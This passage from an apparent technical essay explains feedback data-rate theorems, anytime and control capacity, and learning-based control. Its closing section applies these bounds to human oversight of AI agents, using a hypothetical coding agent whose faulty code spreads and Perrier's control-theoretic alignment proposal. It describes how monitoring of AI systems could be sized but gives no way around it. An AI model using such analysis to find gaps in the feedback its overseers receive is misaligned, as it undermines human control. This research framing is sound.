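
The size of a system therefore does not determine how much feedback it needs. A system with 10,000 variables and a single unstable mode with multiplier 1.5 needs the same 0.585 bits as the one-variable example. A hundred modes that each grow by 1% per step need about 1.44 bits. *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, by Nair, Evans and colleagues, proves that the minimum is attainable by using a scheme that gives each unstable mode bits roughly in proportion to the logarithm of its multiplier and gives none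 to the stable modes.

In continuous time, a deviation that doubles every τ hours grows by a factor of 2^(h/τ) in h hours. Feedback must therefore supply more than h/τ bits in that time, or more than 1/τ bits per hour, however often the sensor takes measurements. A deviation that doubles every 15 minutes requires more than 4 bits an hour, and one that doubles every six hours requires more than 4 bits a day. If the whole system runs ten times as fast, the doubling times are ten times shorter and the required rate is ten times higher. The reviewer from earlier, whose 60 yes/no answers an hour carry at most 60 bits, could at best keep up with a deviation that doubles slightly less often than once a minute.

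A fixed delay does not change the minimum rate. Sahai and Mitter show that if every correction is based on messages that are v steps old, the system can still be stable, but the bound on its deviation is larger by a factor of λᵛ. With λ = 1.5 and a delay of ten steps, this factor is about 58. A person who watches a slow process can accept such a delay if the larger deviation does no harm, but sending more bits does not make up for a correction that arrives too late.

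### Why channel capacity is not enough

The discussion so far has assumed that every message arrives intact. If messages can be lost or garbled, the minimum applies to the channel's Shannon capacity instead of R, so the capacity must be at least log₂ λ. Sahai and Mitter show that this requirement still applies if deviations may be unlimited with a small probability, such as one in 100,000. But a capacity above log₂ λ does not guarantee the kind of stability that engineers usually want.

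The difficulty already appears when messages are reliable but their size varies. Suppose the channel carries R bits at each step, where a coin toss sets R to 0 or 2. The average of 1 bit is well above the 0.585 that λ = 1.5 requires. However, engineers often want the average squared deviation to stay bounded. Martins, Dahleh and Elia proved that this requires the average of λ²/2²ᴿ over the possible values of R to be below 1, as Franceschetti explains in *The Complex Braid of Communication and Control*. This quantity is 2.25 at 0 bits and 0.14 at 2 bits, so its average is about 1.2 and the average squared deviation grows without limit. A steady 1 bit per step gives 0.56, which is enough. Strictly alternating between 0 and 2 bits is also enough, because long runs of 0 bits never occur.

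Sending more data when the channel works cannot always make up for the steps when it fails. Sahai and Mitter consider a channel that delivers a real number with perfect precision half the time and otherwise delivers nothing. Its capacity is infinite, since one real number can hold any number of digits. Whenever a number arrives, the controller cancels the deviation completely. But each further failure in a row halves the probability of the run and multiplies the squared deviation by 1.5² = 2.25. Each extra step in a run therefore multiplies its contribution to the average squared deviation by 2.25/2 = 1.125, so that average is infinite. The average size of the deviation remains finite because 1.5/2 is less than 1. Whether the channel is good enough thus depends on how heavily large deviations count.

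A channel that is good enough for monitoring a system may not be good enough for controlling it. Suppose another controller has already stabilised the system, and an outside observer receives measurements through the same unreliable channel. The observer's average squared error stays bounded, even if the observer guesses zero whenever nothing arrives. A missed measurement leads to one bad estimate but does not affect the system, whereas a controller's mistake changes the state, and the system amplifies that change at the next step.

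### Anytime capacity

Shannon's coding theorem applies when a long delay is acceptable and the probability of error only has to be small. In a control loop, an error does more damage the longer it goes uncorrected. If the controller misread a message d steps ago and still hasn't corrected the mistake, the resulting deviation has grown by a factor of λᵈ. The probability that an error remains uncorrected after d steps must therefore fall at least as fast as the damage grows.

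Sahai and Mitter make this precise with a measure they call anytime capacity. New bits arrive at the sender continually, and the receiver keeps revising its estimates of all the earlier ones. The channel has anytime reliability α at a given rate if

P(some bit at least d steps old is still wrong) ≤ K × 2⁻ᵅᵈ

for every delay d, where K is a constant. The anytime capacity C(α) is the highest rate at which the channel can do this. The name refers to the fact that the controller may ask for its best estimate at any time and must get a more reliable answer the longer it has waited.

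How large α must be depends on the kind of stability required. Suppose the average of |x|ᵑ must stay bounded, where η = 2 gives the mean squared deviation. An error that has lasted d steps adds about λᵑᵈ times its probability to this average, so the probability must fall faster than λ⁻ᵑᵈ. Sahai and Mitter prove that control is possible if the channel can carry more than log₂ λ bits per step with a reliability α above η log₂ λ. Apart from borderline cases, they prove that both conditions are also necessary. If λ = 2 and η = 2, α must exceed 2, and the chance that an old error survives must fall by more than a factor of four per step. After ten steps, the deviation caused by such an error has grown about a thousandfold and its square about a millionfold.

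The proof that this much reliability is necessary uses the controller to communicate. A sender simulates the unstable system and chooses disturbances that encode a message. If the controller keeps the system stable, its corrections must nearly cancel these disturbances, so anyone who sees the corrections can reconstruct the message. The system's growth also amplifies the effect of each early bit, making the bit easier to read over time. Any channel that is good enough for control can therefore also support this demanding kind of communication.

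The sufficiency proof assumes that the sensor has access to what the controller received, so that it can send corrections for lost or garbled messages. If the channel has only finitely many possible outputs, the sensor can get this information without a separate return channel. The controller can add small movements to its control actions, and the sensor can detect from them which output arrived. Each movement disturbs the system briefly, and the controller undoes its effect at the next step.

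When a system has several unstable modes, messages about different modes can need different reliability. In the second part of their work, Sahai and Mitter consider two modes with multipliers of about 1.27 and 1.04, which together need 0.39 bits per step. The channel loses 40% of its bits, so its Shannon capacity is 0.6 bits per step. They require the average cube of the deviation to stay bounded, which for the faster mode means a reliability of 1.02. The channel carries only about 0.38 bits per step at this reliability, so control fails if all messages are treated equally. Control succeeds if messages about the faster mode have priority, because the slower mode needs a reliability of only 0.15. An overseer with enough total capacity may still fail if urgent corrections get no priority over routine ones.

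### Rare but very large deviations

A large anytime capacity makes large deviations rarer but usually does not rule them out. In the example with a 50% loss rate, a run of n failures has probability 1/2ⁿ and leads to a deviation of roughly 1.5ⁿ. The probability of a deviation larger than m therefore falls roughly as m⁻¹·⁷, a power-law tail, so a tenfold larger deviation is only about 50 times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a deviation ten times the standard deviation practically never occurs.

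Sahai and Mitter prove that no scheme can avoid power-law tails in the deviation for a wide class of channels, those with finitely many inputs and outputs, independent errors from step to step, and a zero-error capacity of zero. Zero-error capacity is the highest rate at which messages can be sent with no chance of error. It is zero for a reviewer whose yes/no verdicts are each wrong at random 11% of the time, even though the Shannon capacity is about half a bit per verdict. Asking again reduces the chance of a mistake, but every verdict in a finite series could still be wrong. The probability of this falls exponentially with the length of the series while the deviation grows exponentially, which together produce a power law. Channels with normally distributed noise and limited average power are different, because the probability of very large errors falls much faster with their size if the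 sender can see what arrived.

Franceschetti orders the three kinds of capacity by strictness. The summary below combines this ordering with Sahai and Mitter's theorems for channels with finitely many inputs and outputs and independent errors.

| Capacity that exceeds log₂ λ | Demand on errors | What the controller can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon capacity | Rare after a long enough delay | Very large deviations are rare, but the average squared deviation may be infinite |
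| Anytime capacity with α above η log₂ λ | Rarer by a factor of 2ᵅ with each step of delay | The average of \|x\| to the power η stays bounded |
| Zero-error capacity (if the sender sees what arrived) | None after a fixed delay | The deviation never leaves a fixed range |

If there are no disturbances and only the starting point is unknown, Shannon capacity is enough to bring the deviation to zero with probability 1. The stricter capacities matter because disturbances keep creating new uncertainty, so the system is exposed to bad runs of messages for as long as it operates.

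Large deviations matter even more when the size of corrections is limited. Suppose λ is 1.5 and the controller can change x by at most 1.5 per step. A deviation of 4 grows to 6, the largest correction reduces it only to 4.5, and it keeps growing. Once a deviation exceeds 3, the controller cannot bring it back, even without further disturbances. With a power-law tail, such a deviation eventually occurs, so permanent control with limited corrections requires a zero-error capacity of at least log₂ λ.

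### Corrections that act unpredictably

Perfect information does not help if the controller's actions have unpredictable effects. Ranade and Sahai study this half of the loop with the equation

x(t+1) = a[x(t) + B(t)u(t)],

where a is the growth factor, like λ above, and B(t) is a random number that determines how strongly the correction acts. The controller sees x and knows the probabilities of the different values of B, but learns each value only from its effect. An encoder can protect a message by adding redundancy, but nothing comparable can protect a push on a physical object from its own unreliability.

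Ranade and Sahai define control capacity as the fastest rate, in bits per step, at which corrections can shrink the deviation when a = 1. This is how fast a controller can remove uncertainty from the system. By the data-rate theorem, the system creates uncertainty at log₂ a bits per step, so it is stable if the control capacity exceeds log₂ a and unstable if the capacity falls short.

Suppose that corrections have their intended effect on average, but with a standard deviation of 50%, so that B has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. If the controller sets u = −kx, the correction multiplies x by 1 − kB, and the average square of this factor is

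1 − 2kμ + k²(μ² + σ²).

The best choice is k = μ/(μ² + σ²) = 0.8, so the controller should attempt to remove only 80% of the deviation. A full correction would overshoot too badly when B is large. The average squared deviation then falls to a fifth of what it was, while growth multiplies it by a². Control succeeds if a² is less than 5, or a less than about 2.24. In general, the control capacity for squared deviations is

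½ log₂(1 + μ²/σ²),

which is about 1.16 bits here. More frequent or more precise measurements cannot raise this figure, unless they also reveal something about B before the controller acts.

As with noisy channels, the answer depends on the kind of stability required. If B always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, a full correction removes at least half of the deviation every time. The capacity for guaranteed control is therefore 1 bit, and the system stays within a fixed range if a is at most 2. If there is any chance that the correction does nothing, the guaranteed capacity is zero, because corrections could fail any number of times in a row.

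A correction that removes the deviation entirely half the time and otherwise has no effect has a capacity of ½ bit for squared deviations. This allows a growth factor of at most √2, or about 1.41, so a factor of 1.5 is too much, as it was when half of the sensor's messages were lost. The weakest sense of stability requires only that very large deviations stay rare. In that sense the capacity is infinite, because a correction eventually removes the deviation entirely.

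One bit of advance information about B can add more than one bit of control capacity. Suppose a correction changes x by 90% to 110% of the intended amount, uniformly distributed, but is as likely to push in the wrong direction as in the right one. The mean of B is then zero, so the capacity for squared deviations is zero and the controller does best to do nothing. If a single bit reveals the direction before each correction, the capacity rises to about 4.1 bits. Ranade and Sahai found a similar effect in some of their examples, while in others the first bit added less than one bit of capacity. So if an overseer's instructions have uncertain effects, testing what those effects will be may be more useful than measuring the deviation more often.

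Ranade and Sahai assume that the controller observes the state with at most some added noise, so their threshold applies in addition to the data-rate theorem. A controller must both receive enough bits and make corrections that are not too erratic, and perfecting either one does not make up for a shortfall in the other.

### Nonlinear systems

In a linear system, a deviation grows by the same factor in every state, but in a nonlinear system the growth rate varies with the state, so the required data rate depends on the target. Nair and colleagues prove that, for a smooth system without noise, the minimum rate for holding it at a fixed point depends only on how fast small deviations grow near that point. This rate is again the sum of log₂ |λᵢ| over the unstable modes, with the multipliers λᵢ taken from the linear approximation at the target. They assume that the sensor measures the full state,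 that the starting state lies in a known bounded region and that suitable corrections can bring the system from there to the target.

In the first phase of their scheme, the sensor uses a high data rate to guide the system close to its target. In the second, it needs a rate only slightly above the local minimum. The first phase lasts a limited time, so it doesn't affect the long-run average rate, but it could require more bits per second than the sensor can send.

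A simple example is the equation

x(t+1) = 4x(t)[1 − x(t)] + u(t).

Without corrections, the system stays at 0 or 0.75 if it starts exactly there. The slope of the curve 4x(1 − x) is 4 at 0 and −2 at 0.75, so at each step a small deviation from 0 quadruples, while one from 0.75 doubles and changes sign. Holding the system at 0 requires more than 2 bits of feedback per step, and holding it at 0.75 requires more than 1. But keeping x between 0 and 1 requires no feedback, because 4x(1 − x) never leaves that range when x starts in it.

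The last of these aims is called set invariance, and it needs a different measure of the data rate. Nair and colleagues also introduced topological feedback entropy for systems that change in discrete steps, and Colonius and Kawan introduced invariance entropy for continuous time. In discrete time the two are equivalent. Both give the smallest average rate at which a controller can keep the state inside a chosen bounded region. Kawan and Yüksel explain the definition of invariance entropy by counting control sequences, which are plans that fix all corrections in advance. Let r(T) be the smallest number of plans such that, for every starting point in the region, at least one plan keeps the system inside for T steps. The entropy is the limit of

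(1/T) log₂ r(T)

as T grows. With n bits a controller can distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases and so choose among at most 2ⁿ plans, which is why the number of plans measures the information required.

In the example above, the plan "never correct" works for every starting point between 0 and 1, so r(T) is 1 and the entropy is zero. For the linear equation x(t+1) = λx(t) + u(t) and a region of length L, the distance between two states under the same plan grows by a factor of λᵀ in T steps, so one plan works only for starting points within L/λᵀ of each other. Covering the region takes at least λᵀ plans, so the entropy is at least log₂ λ, the same minimum as before.

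Kawan and Yüksel distinguish three aims that are fundamentally different in nonlinear systems:

- Local stabilisation brings the state to a point, and the linear approximation there gives the minimum rate.
- Set invariance keeps the state inside a bounded region. Invariance entropy defines the minimum rate, but linear approximations help to calculate it only under special assumptions.
- Global stabilisation must cope with states anywhere, including after unlimited disturbances, and linear approximations are of almost no use.

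For linear systems, similar methods work for all three aims and lead to the same sum of logarithms. For nonlinear systems, a low data rate for one aim is no evidence about the rates needed for the others.

Kawan and Yüksel extend the counting of plans to systems with random disturbances, for which there may be no finite set of plans that keeps the state inside a bounded region forever. They require only that the proportion of time the state spends in each region approaches a fixed value over time. They then count the plans needed to keep the state in a region for a stated fraction of the time, with a stated probability. This gives lower bounds on the channel capacity, including for noisy channels in a simple class of one-variable systems. For some systems, the bound depends on both how fast deviations grow in each region and how much time the system spends there. A system that spends most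 of its time where deviations grow slowly may need less feedback than its most unstable region would suggest, but calculating this requires a model of its behavior in each region.

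## Controlling a system while still learning how it behaves

The data-rate theorem assumes that the controller knows how fast deviations grow and what each correction will do. Someone who starts supervising an unfamiliar system knows neither, and must learn both while keeping the system within limits. Most of the theory on this problem covers linear systems. It shows that a controller that doesn't know the system needs more observations as well as more bits, and performs worse, than one that does. For some systems, this ignorance adds far more to the difficulty of control than instability does.

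### Probing and control

Take a single deviation x again, but suppose the controller knows neither the growth factor a nor the strength b of its corrections:

x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t) + w(t),

where w(t) is random noise. If the controller always applies u = −1.2x, the next deviation is (a − 1.2b)x plus noise, so the data reveal only the value of a − 1.2b. This is 0.3 for a system with a = 1.5 and b = 1, and also for one with a = 2.1 and b = 1.5. No amount of data can tell these systems apart while the controller keeps to its rule, yet they call for different rules. For instance, if a squared deviation costs 2.2 times as much as a squared correction of the same size, the best multiplier is 1.2 for the first system and about 1.26 for the second.

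To tell the two systems apart, the controller has to probe by deliberately departing from its rule. Suppose it adds a push of 0.1 in a random direction at each step. The push shifts the next deviation by 0.1 in one system and by 0.15 in the other. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this difference takes about 1,600 steps to reach two standard errors. Pushes ten times as large need only 16 steps, but each adds a hundred times as much to the squared deviation.

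*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) works out how much this conflict worsens performance. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, the standard problem of minimising a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared corrections, and "online" means the controller learns while it operates. The paper measures regret against the best linear rule for the true system.

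A rough calculation gives the form of their answer. Suppose the controller probes the system for T steps with pushes whose average square is s², which adds about Ts² to the cost. Its estimates then have a squared error of about 1/(Ts²). Relying on them for the next T steps adds about T times that error, or 1/s². The total added cost, Ts² + 1/s², is smallest when s² = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

Simchowitz and Foster proved that regret cannot grow more slowly than √T in general, which refuted a conjecture that it might grow only as the logarithm of T. For every method and almost every system, there is a similar system on which the method's regret is at least of order √T. A simple method achieves this rate by re-estimating the system at intervals that double in length, applying the rule that would be best if the latest estimate were exact, and adding random pushes that shrink over time. Its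 regret is of order √(d_u²d_xT), up to logarithmic factors, where d_x is the number of state variables and d_u is the number of correction variables.

The main results assume normally distributed noise that disturbs every state variable. The method also has to start with a rule that already keeps the system stable, so its guarantee covers only improvements to that rule.

### Systems that are hard to learn

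Finding a stabilising rule can be much harder than using one. Suppose a controller can influence a deviation only through a second variable, and it is unknown whether raising that variable raises or lowers the deviation. The controller has to learn which, because corrections with the wrong sign make the deviation worse. The number of observations this takes grows without limit as the link between the two variables weakens.

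Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, extended this example to a chain of variables. The controller pushes one end, each link passes on a fraction μ of the push, and the deviation that needs correcting is at the other end. If μ is ½ and the push crosses ten links, it arrives with 1/1,024 of its strength, in noise with a standard deviation of 1. They proved that a controller can reliably stabilise every system in a class that includes such chains only if the number of observations N satisfies

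Nσ² ≥ ½ (1/μ)^(2κ−2) × ((1−μ)/μ)² × log(1/(3δ)),

where σ² limits the average squared push and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. The controllability index κ is the number of steps a correction needs to reach every variable. With μ = ½, σ² = 1 and δ = 1%, the bound gives these figures:

| Steps for a correction to reach every variable | Observations needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 5 | 450 |
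| 10 | 460,000 |
| 20 | 480 billion |

All this difficulty comes from not knowing the system. The chain's only persistent mode has a multiplier of 1, so by the data-rate theorem any positive data rate is enough for a controller that knows the sign. Tsiamis and colleagues' theorem assumes that no mode grows exponentially on its own, which gives the learner time to collect data. Their proof also relies on noise that disturbs only some of the variables, since noise throughout the chain would help to reveal the links. They leave open whether stabilisation can be this hard when noise reaches every variable.

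In *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn*, Tsiamis and Pappas (2021) had already found the same exponential growth for identification, the task of estimating a system's parameters. They also assumed that no mode grows exponentially, and showed that the number of observations needed grows only polynomially with the number of variables when noise or corrections act directly on every variable. A system that is hard to identify is not necessarily hard to control, because a controller may not need to know every parameter. The later proof established the exponential growth for stabilisation itself.

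Regret can grow exponentially too, even when noise reaches every variable. For some systems with n variables, Tsiamis and colleagues prove that it eventually exceeds

2^((κ−1)/2) / (4√n) × √T.

The factor in front of √T is about 40 for n = 21 and κ = 20, and about 29,000 for n = 41 and κ = 40. The factor grows because each variable in the chain accumulates the one before it, so a small probe at one end becomes a very large deviation at the other.

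If every link has at least some minimum strength, the number of observations grows at most exponentially with κ. Learning is therefore fairly easy when corrections reach every variable within a few steps, even in a large system. However, according to *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025), standard methods that first learn the whole system need samples at least in proportion to the number of variables. With 10,000 variables and a single unstable mode with multiplier 1.5, such methods would need on the order of 10,000 samples, although 0.585 bits per step are enough once the controller knows the system.

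### Rate limits with an uncertain model

Now suppose the sensor's messages are also limited, and the controller knows only that the growth factor lies between λ − ε and λ + ε. Even if the sensor reports x exactly, the uncorrected next value could lie anywhere in a range of width 2ε|x|. The best correction centres this range on zero, but the deviation can still be as large as ε|x|. If ε is 1 or more, the deviation may never shrink, however many bits the sensor sends.

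Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, combined this limit with the data-rate theorem. They proved that ε must be below 1 and that each message must distinguish more than

N = 2 log(1−ε) / log[(λ−ε)/(λ+ε)]

cases, so the rate must exceed log₂ N bits per step. For λ = 3, the uncertainty has this effect:

| Uncertainty about the growth factor | Bits needed per step | Bits needed if the factor were known to be the largest in the range |
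|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| ±0.1 | 1.66 | 1.63 |
| ±0.5 | 2.04 | 1.81 |
| ±0.9 | 2.90 | 1.96 |
| ±1 | No rate is enough | 2.00 |

In these examples, a rate based only on the worst growth factor in the range would be too low. Uncertainty about the factor matters more when x is large, so the best sensor uses finer divisions for large deviations than for small ones. The formula is exact for systems with one variable, but Okano and Ishii assume no outside disturbances and a controller that never narrows the range through experience. If the factor stayed constant, the controller could estimate it by comparing successive deviations, and the extra rate required by the uncertainty would gradually disappear. The extra rate can remain necessary if the factor may change at every step.

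*Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) studies a case in which learning cannot help. The growth factor takes a new random value at each step, with no upper limit, and the controller knows only the probabilities. Even with perfect measurements, the average squared deviation can stay bounded only if the factor's variance is below 1. This resembles the condition on ε, because misjudging the factor by 1 creates a new deviation as large as the old one.

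When the variance is below 1, Kostina and colleagues prove that some fixed number of bits per step is enough, provided that extreme growth factors and disturbances are rare enough (both must have finite moments of an order slightly above four). Their controller normally receives the position of x within an expected range. If x leaves the range, the sensor sends an alarm, and the controller stops correcting and widens the range at each step until it contains x again. The alarm needs only one extra codeword, so the messages stay short even after a very large jump.

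The properties of the channel may also be unknown. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control for LQR with Unknown Packet Loss Rate*, use a limited sample to estimate how often messages get lost, then design the controller as if the estimate were exact. They calculate how large the estimate's error can be before the system becomes unstable, and how many samples are enough to keep it stable.

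*Data-driven control of linear systems using quantized data* (Li and Yang, 2026) also shows how a controller can learn an unknown system from coarse messages alone. The method first applies varied pushes and records rounded measurements, then computes a control rule from the record and uses it. Suppose a system has one variable, x, which starts between −1 and 1. Each step at most doubles the size of x, and a push shifts it by at most 1. The possible range of x grows to ±3, ±7 and ±15 over the next three steps. Reporting x to within 0.01 at the start and after each step takes 7, 9, 10 and 11 bits, or 37 in total.

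The precision needed depends on the unknown system, so nobody can be certain in advance that 0.01 is enough. But Li and Yang give a test that uses only the recorded data, and passing it guarantees that the computed rule is stabilising. The sensor can then switch to a fixed number of divisions, and the deviation shrinks exponentially if this number is large enough. These guarantees assume no noise, so a short record can be enough.

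With noise, the controller has to keep refining its rule. *Quantized Online LQR* (Han, Kostina and Hassibi, 2026) considers a machine that measures its own state and applies its own corrections, but lacks the weights for trading off deviations against corrections. The machine sends estimates of its dynamics to a remote controller, which has the weights and sends back a rule for choosing corrections. Han and colleagues prove that a total number of bits proportional to log T is necessary and sufficient for regret of order √T.

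The logarithm comes from the precision required of the rule. For the total regret to be of order √T, the average loss per step must be of order 1/√T. This loss is proportional to the squared error in the rule, so the error in each number must be about T^(−1/4), and specifying a number that precisely takes ¼ log₂ T bits. A machine with four state variables and two correction variables needs a rule with eight numbers, so the lower bound is 2 log₂ T bits, minus a constant. Each doubling of the operating time adds only two bits to the bound. Han and colleagues' method uses more bits, partly because it sends all 24 parameters of the dynamics.

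This result is consistent with the data-rate theorem because the fast feedback loop runs inside the machine and never uses the limited channel. The result requires that the machine has a stabilising rule from the start, that the link from the controller back to the machine is unlimited, and that the dynamics and the weights stay the same.

### The cost of a moving target

A system may need to match a target that changes, such as a person's current instructions. Let G(t) be the target at step t, known only to the overseer. If the system must match the target at every step, the overseer's messages must determine the whole sequence G(1), …, G(T). Messages with a total of B bits cannot determine a sequence whose entropy is greater than B, so

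B ≥ H(G(1), …, G(T)).

The right-hand side divided by T approaches the entropy rate h, which is the average uncertainty about the next target given all the earlier ones. The overseer must therefore send at least h bits per step in the long run, so the required total grows in proportion to time. The count has to include silence, because sending no message can signal to the system that nothing has changed.

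For the dial with four positions, 2 bits are enough forever if the target never changes. Suppose instead that at each step the target has a 1% chance of moving to one of the other three positions at random. The entropy of whether it moves is 0.081 bits, and specifying the new position adds 0.01 × log₂ 3, or 0.016 bits, so the entropy rate is about 0.097 bits per step. Predictable changes add nothing to this rate, so a target that alternates between two positions at every step has an entropy rate of zero.

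The table compares this with earlier examples. The figures are minimum totals, without the constant in the bound of Han and colleagues.

| What the messages must achieve | Total bits in 10,000 steps | Total bits in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Convey a fixed dial position | 2 | 2 |
| Refine a fixed rule with eight numbers | 27 | 40 |
| Convey a dial position that changes 1% of the time | 970 | 97,000 |
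| Stabilise a deviation that grows by half every step | 5,850 | 585,000 |

Tolerating some errors lowers the required rate. The rate–distortion function gives the fewest bits per step that keep the average error at or below a chosen level D. If the dial may be wrong in 0.1% of steps, the errors can leave at most about 0.013 bits of uncertainty per step, so the overseer must still send at least 0.084 bits per step.

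For a numerical target that drifts randomly, D can stand for the average squared error. Suppose that the target moves at each step by a normally distributed amount with variance σ². The system's uncertainty about the target rises from D to D + σ², and the next message must reduce it to D again. This takes at least

½ log₂(1 + σ²/D)

bits per step. With σ² = 1, the rate is 0.5 bits for D = 1 and 0.07 bits for D = 10. It is never zero for a finite D, because a target that drifts like this will eventually move arbitrarily far from its last reported position.

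Learning theory has related results, measured in other units. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) bounds the error rate and the number of label requests for a learner whose correct classification rule may change every round. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among actions whose average rewards it doesn't know. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives an upper limit on the average regret per round that depends on the entropy rate of the best action. The limit is low when past best actions largely determine the next one. An agent that asks a mentor for help may be able to ask less and less often, but only if the mentor's policy stays fixed.

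### A sketch of a joint theorem

An overseer may have to stabilise a system, learn its dynamics and convey a changing target, all over the same channel. There seems to be no theorem that covers the three tasks together, so the argument below is only a sketch of what one would have to prove. Let S be the bits per step needed for stabilising, K the bits per step for tracking the target, and I(T) the total needed to identify the dynamics well enough for T steps. Any method that does all three also does each one, so its average rate R must satisfy

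R ≥ max[S, K, I(T)/T].

A rate slightly above the sum S + K + I(T)/T would be enough if separate messages could handle the tasks without interfering with one another. With S = 0.585, K = 0.097 and I(T) = 40 bits over a million steps, the largest term is 0.585 and the sum is about 0.682. Identification adds only 0.00004 to the sum and does not affect the largest term.

Whether the communication rates needed for stabilising and tracking add up depends on whether the system must respond to them separately. If the overseer keeps one variable stable and independently tells the system which dial position to use, messages about the variable's disturbances contain no information about the dial position. When two quantities are independent, the information that messages carry about both together is at least the sum of what they carry about each, so the rate must be at least S + K.

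The same bits can serve both tasks if only the distance between the system and its target matters. Let e be that distance, and suppose that

e(t+1) = λe(t) + u(t) + w(t) + v(t),

where w is a disturbance and v is an unpredictable movement of the target. The overseer can report e without saying which of the two caused it. If both are normally distributed with variances σ_w² and σ_v², and each message must reduce the uncertainty about e to a variance of D, the minimum rate is

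½ log₂[λ² + (σ_w² + σ_v²)/D].

With λ = 1.5 and both variances and D equal to 1, the minimum is 1.04 bits per step. At the same precision, stabilising against the disturbance alone takes 0.85 bits and tracking the target alone takes 0.5, so doing both together takes 0.31 bits less than the sum of the two. As D grows, the minimum approaches log₂ λ, and the target's movements add almost nothing to it.

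This formula covers one variable with normal noise. Kostina and Hassibi's *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) derives a lower bound on the rate needed for a chosen control cost. The bound also applies to systems with several variables, other kinds of noise and incomplete measurements. Their companion paper, *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control. Part II* (2016), shows that a fairly simple method of rounding measurements comes close to the bound if the noise is smooth enough. Both papers assume the system's dynamics are known, so a joint theorem would have to extend their results.

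Some bits must also be sent more reliably than others, which a total bit count doesn't show. *Source coding and channel requirements for unstable processes* divides the information in an unstable process into two streams. One carries at least log₂ λ bits per step and needs anytime reliability, while the other needs only a sufficient rate. A joint theorem would need a separate condition for each stream.

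Measurements sent for control can also help with identification, as in the method of Li and Yang. But a controller that always follows the same rule learns only the combined effect of growth and correction, like the one that could observe only a − 1.2b. More bits cannot separate the two, so the controller has to probe the system by varying its corrections and accept some loss of performance. A joint theorem would therefore need to bound this loss, or regret, as well as the number of bits. If the dynamics keep changing unpredictably, identification becomes another tracking task, and I(T)/T no longer falls to zero.

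Another difficulty is that long-run averages ignore what happens at the start. Suppose again that deviations grow by half every step and that the controller can move x by at most 1.5, so the controller cannot recover from a deviation above 3. If x starts at 0.1 and the controller doesn't yet know which way its corrections push, it can safely wait eight steps, after which x is about 2.6. By the ninth step x is above 3.8, and learning the direction no longer helps. Simchowitz and Foster, and Han and colleagues, avoid this problem in their theorems by assuming a stabilising rule at the start. Tsiamis and colleagues avoid it in their hard cases by excluding exponential growth. A joint theorem without either assumption would have to bound how much the controller can learn before the deviation becomes too large to correct.

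## Applying the control bounds to AI systems and human reviewers

The control theorems all start from an equation for the system, or from a set of equations that includes the right one. There seems to be no such equation for an AI agent that writes software or handles payments. If a deviation grows by a factor of λ at each step, the data-rate theorem requires more than log₂ λ bits of feedback per step, so it gives a number only once someone knows what grows and how fast. A few recent papers apply control theory, economics or information theory to AI oversight. However, deviations don't grow exponentially in any of the models they work through, so the theorem would require almost no feedback from the overseer.

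### What someone would have to identify

Suppose that a coding agent maintains a company's software and imitates the code it finds there. One function converts dates wrongly, and each faulty function leads the agent to write one more like it every day, so the number of faulty functions doubles daily. Before anyone could apply a data-rate bound to this agent, they would have to identify four things:

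- The state, which is a set of numbers that determines what happens next, apart from chance. Here the number of faulty functions might be enough. For agents in general, the state includes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the text it is working from and any files or accounts it can change.
- The variables to keep within limits, such as at most 50 faulty functions. Honesty cannot serve as a variable until someone has a way to measure it.
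- The unstable modes and their growth factors. This example has one mode, which doubles daily and so requires more than one bit of feedback a day.
- The speed of the loop, from a measurement to the moment a correction takes effect. If a reviewer takes a week, one faulty function has become 128.

To estimate the growth factor, engineers could plant 10 faulty functions in one copy of the software and 20 in another, let the agent work on each copy for a day, and count the faulty functions again. If the counts double to 20 and 40, the deviation grows in proportion to its size, at least while it is small. But this experiment measures only faults that somebody thought of planting, and an unstable mode that nobody has looked for adds just as much to the required rate.

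The data-rate theorem also assumes that a correction shifts the state by a chosen amount, so it cannot bring different possible states together. Many software corrections do bring them together. If the company rebuilds the agent's workspace from a clean copy every morning, every deviation in the workspace returns to zero, and nobody has to measure it. Ashby's law has the same exception for a single response that deals with many disturbances. But a clean restart also erases useful work, and it doesn't undo payments or emails that have already gone out. The theorem is therefore relevant mainly to deviations that a restart can't remove, or could remove only by erasing too much useful work.

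### A proposal to base alignment on control theory

Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, argues that formal control theory should be central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Perrier objects that much alignment research consists of hard-to-generalise observations about particular models, and that researchers rarely study how safety measures affect one another. Perrier's proposed "Alignment Control Stack" divides an AI system and its surroundings into ten layers, from computer hardware through training and behaviour up to society. For each layer, it lists what people can measure and what they can adjust. At the behaviour layer, for example, a system can refer an output to a person when the model's confidence is low, and people can measure the workload this creates.

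Perrier wants the controller at each layer to guarantee something about its effect on the next layer, such as a limit on how much it amplifies a deviation. If training amplified any deviation in the data at most threefold, and an output filter let through at most a quarter of any deviation in behaviour, together they would pass on at most three quarters of the original deviation. The paper gives no such figures for a real model.

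Its worked example links the training layer to the behaviour layer. Perrier describes training by the equation

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + ξ(t),

where w is the list of the model's weights, u is the adjustment that the developers choose and ξ is random noise. A safety score, for instance for toxic language, is a weighted sum of the weights plus more noise. The standard solution for linear systems with normal noise then has two parts: a filter that estimates the weights from the score, and a rule that chooses the adjustment from the estimate.

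Every multiplier in this equation is 1, so the weights drift, but no deviation grows by itself. Any positive data rate is therefore enough to control them, however large the model. The main text derives no minimum data rate or channel capacity, and this example could not produce one that rises with capability.

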